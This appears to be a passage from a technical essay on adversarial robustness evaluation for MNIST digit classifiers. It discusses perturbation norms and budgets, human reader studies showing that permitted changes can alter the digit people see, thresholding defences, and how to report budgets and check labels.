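| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If each pixel can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker can draw a new stroke in dark grey on a black background and fade the existing strokes to 0.7. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4. This is close to the median distance to a different digit, which Carlini and colleagues put at no more than 9 in their guide.

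Inkawhich writes that the changes become noticeable at a budget of 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, but that people can still identify the digit in every case. The tutorial shows five images per budget and reports no test of whether people could read them. The claim is plausible for FGSM, which scatters its changes over the whole image, but it doesn't hold for every image the budget allows.

### Changes that alter the digit people see

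Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small changes that make people see a different digit. Their program used no gradients from the tested networks. For each of 100 random test images, it rotated training images of other digits by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, sheared and resized them, and chose the closest match. It then moved the test image towards that match as far as the L∞ budget allowed. An L0 version copied over only the groups of pixels that mattered. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

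Forty readers each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the readers chose the same different digit.

| Images | Share whose digit changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| L0, automatic (median of 25 pixels) | 55% |

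The readers were reliable. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The rates for altered images are less precise. With 100 images, the standard error of the 21% figure is 4 points, and each altered image had an average of only about six readings. The rates are also closer to minimums, because a better search might change more digits.

These results limit the robust accuracy of a network that labels every image as people do. When a permitted change makes people see a new digit, the network would give the new digit too, and this would count as an error because the original label is still treated as correct. The network could therefore score at most about 79% at ε = 0.3 and, judging by the images altered by hand, about 12% at ε = 0.4.

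### Networks that ignore real changes

One network in the study came with a proof that it keeps at least 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies to the altered image. On the 100 images altered automatically at this ε, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human readers' on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, its label matched theirs on 12%.

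Tramèr and colleagues also compared networks on only the images whose digit had changed. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of them and an adversarially trained one on none. These two figures come from only 21 images, but a wider test also found that networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

Such networks can still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST contains few images that would expose them. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to predict whether an MNIST image is an 8, even after changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

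There is weaker evidence of the same problem in photographs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within the standard budget of 8/255 quite often affected what people saw in an image as well as how the network classified it. The people were a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes, which made them more likely to pick the attack's target.

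### Why no norm matches what people see

A norm measures the size of pixel changes but not whether they form a stroke. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists some of the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST, excluding 1s. One of these pairs, a 7 and a 9, appears below with two changes that leave a digit readable. The noise figures use the earlier example image with 634 black pixels.

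| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Same digit to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Random noise of ±0.3, then clipping | 442 | 6.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| From the 7 to the 9 | 91 | 3.21 | 0.996 | No |

The noise is a larger change than turning the 7 into a 9 under both L0 and L2. It is smaller under L∞, as it should be, but a single white dot is then the largest change of all.

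Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance between images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, any two images of the same digit would be nearer to each other than either is to an image of a different digit. A program could then store one example of each digit and classify any image without error by its nearest example.

### Fooling the challenge network under other norms

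In 2017, Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen dropped the L∞ limit of the MNIST challenge in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. Their elastic-net attack, EAD, adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini and Wagner attack to concentrate the changes in a few pixels. They made the images using three undefended networks, then tested them on the adversarially trained network. The table shows untargeted results for 1,000 images, with distances averaged over the successes. With a larger κ, the attack must produce a more confident error.

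| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

The sample images from EAD at κ = 10 look much less altered than those from PGD, although their average L∞ distance is the same. This is good evidence that L∞ alone doesn't measure visible change. But Sharma and Chen judged the images by eye, and the images they showed come from the setting with 39.9% success. At κ = 30, the average L2 change exceeds the distance between the 7 and the 9 above, so human readers would have to check how many of those images kept their digit. Sharma and Chen thought that PGD at large budgets seemed to turn a 1 into a 3.

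When the network was retrained at ε = 0.4, its accuracy was only 11.35%, the score for answering "1" every time. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network at 0.4 that kept 90% accuracy under PGD, after starting training at a third of that limit. It was doubtful whether this was an achievement, because changes they made by hand at 0.4 altered the digit in 88% of images.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Lukas Schott and colleagues, 2018) measured the challenge network's robustness under three norms. Each entry gives the median distance to the nearest misclassified image that any attack found, with the accuracy against perturbations up to a fixed size in brackets.

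| Network | L∞ (budget 0.3) | L2 (budget 1.5) | L0 (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 (0%) | 1.1 (8%) | 9 (19%) |
| Ordinary, with pixels thresholded at 0.5 | 0.34 (64%) | 0.9 (3%) | 11 (38%) |
| Challenge network | 0.34 (88%) | 1.4 (35%) | 4 (0%) |
| ABS | 0.23 (8%) | 2.3 (80%) | 22 (78%) |
| ABS, with pixels thresholded at 0.5 | 0.44 (77%) | 1.3 (39%) | 36 (82%) |

Adversarial training raised the median L∞ distance fourfold, barely changed the L2 distance, and more than halved the L0 distance. The L2 result depended on the attack. On the challenge network, the median was 4.8 for a gradient attack, 1.4 for an attack that used only the network's predictions, and 1.23 for the later FMN attack.

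ABS, Schott and colleagues' own design, has a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. The altered images that changed its answer often looked like something between two digits. Later work partly supported the idea that ABS classifies digits as people do. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) asked 30 people to judge 820 images, most of them designed to make two networks disagree. Of nine networks, ABS best predicted people's answers. But on Tramèr and colleagues' label-changing images at ε = 0.4, ABS matched people's labels only 18% of the time, and its thresholded version only 8%.

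### Thresholding nearly black-and-white images

When a defense rounds each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5, as Sabre's second version did, an L∞ attacker can flip only the pixels within ε of that threshold. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 pixels.

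With thresholding and no adversarial training, an ordinary network kept at least 88.6% accuracy under repeated gradient steps at ε = 0.3, about as much as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Schott and colleagues used a wider range of attacks and measured only 64% for a thresholded network, so 88.6% was probably too high. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack cut accuracy to 65% for both the thresholded and the adversarially trained network, and flipping five random pixels as well cut it below 50%. Without an attack, both networks misread fewer than 5% of the rotated digits.

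An L2 attacker can get past the threshold by concentrating the change in a few pixels. Moving a black pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared length. An L2 budget of 3 therefore allows 9 / 0.25 = 36 such changes, whereas an L∞ budget of 0.49 can't move even one black pixel across the threshold. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues tested this in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), using a classifier that looks up binary patterns in tables and so has no gradient. With a single threshold at 0.5, only 2.9% of pixel values could cross it under an L∞ budget of 0.15. But with an L2 budget of 3, a random search that pushed one pixel at a time just past the threshold fooled the classifier on about 60% of images.

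Thresholding also erases some changes that people can plainly see, such as a stroke with a brightness of 0.45 on a black background. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after thresholding. Any network that receives the thresholded version must misread at least one of them.

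Thresholding pixels to black or white depends on having few grey pixels. In a photograph, brightness varies over the whole range, so many pixels lie close to any threshold, and thresholding destroys the shading. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, call L∞ robustness on MNIST "a particularly easy case" for this reason. Their adversarially trained networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST but 47% on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on nearly all its training photographs. Even without a defence, MNIST networks were more robust than CIFAR-10 networks for all three architectures in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

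### What MNIST is still good for

The usual argument for MNIST is that it allows exact verification, which can show how many adversarial inputs an attack missed. This is rarely possible for networks that classify photographs. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses another exact method, which suits thresholded networks. It translates the search for an adversarial input into a logical formula with millions of clauses, which a standard solver can then try to satisfy.

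This is a good reason to test attacks on MNIST, but a weaker one to test defences there. Jacobsen and colleagues say MNIST is typically a poor choice for studying defences, but that a defence based on norms should work on MNIST if it works anywhere. Failure on MNIST therefore counts heavily against a defence, but success is little evidence that it would work on photographs. An exact answer also concerns only the network's output, as the network with the proof at 0.4 showed.

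### Choosing and reporting a norm and budget

The norm should match what an attacker could plausibly do. L0 best describes adding a few dots of ink, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, while L∞ or L2 suits faint noise over a whole scan. A network trained using one norm should also be tested with at least one other. Schott and colleagues recommend reporting the median distance because it requires no cut-off, and a plot of accuracy against budget gives more information still. In their results, raising the L∞ cut-off from 0.3 to 0.35 would have put thresholded ABS well ahead of the challenge network.

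For a new MNIST experiment, an L∞ budget of 0.1 is easier to defend than 0.3 because it keeps most of the contrast. Results at 0.3 are still useful for comparison with older work, as long as they come with a note that this budget can change the digit. A complete statement of the budget includes the norm, the value of ε, the pixel scale and the clipping range, for example "L∞, ε = 0.1, pixels from 0 to 1 before normalisation, clipped to that range".

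### Checking labels with human readers

A reader test should use a random sample of the attack's successes, mixed with about as many unaltered digits. Readers shouldn't see the original label or the network's answer, and they need a "not a digit" option so that they don't have to guess at unreadable images. The rule for agreement should be fixed in advance. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) used ten readers and took the most common answer, which can be a label that most of them didn't choose. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring 70% agreement.

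Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, offer a good model for quality control, although they used generated pictures of animals and vehicles. Ten people judged each picture. Every session included five easy pictures to test attention and 30 repeats to test consistency, and these checks excluded 4 of 64 participants. The majority answer predicted the answer of a participant left out of the count about 86% of the time. On pictures designed to make a robust network disagree with another network, the robust networks matched participants only about half the time, no better than chance between two options. Without the 86% figure, inconsistent answers from participants could have explained that result.

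Asking people whether an image looks altered is a separate test from asking which digit it shows, because a digit can look heavily altered and still be an obvious 7. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a protocol for testing whether an image looks altered.

The reader test can then correct the attack's result. Suppose an attack fools the network on 3,000 images, and readers see a new digit in 4 of 100 chosen at random from these. About 120 of the 3,000 successes are invalid, though with a sample this small the true number could be from a few dozen to about 300. If the network's new label matches the new digit readers see, the network has classified the image correctly.
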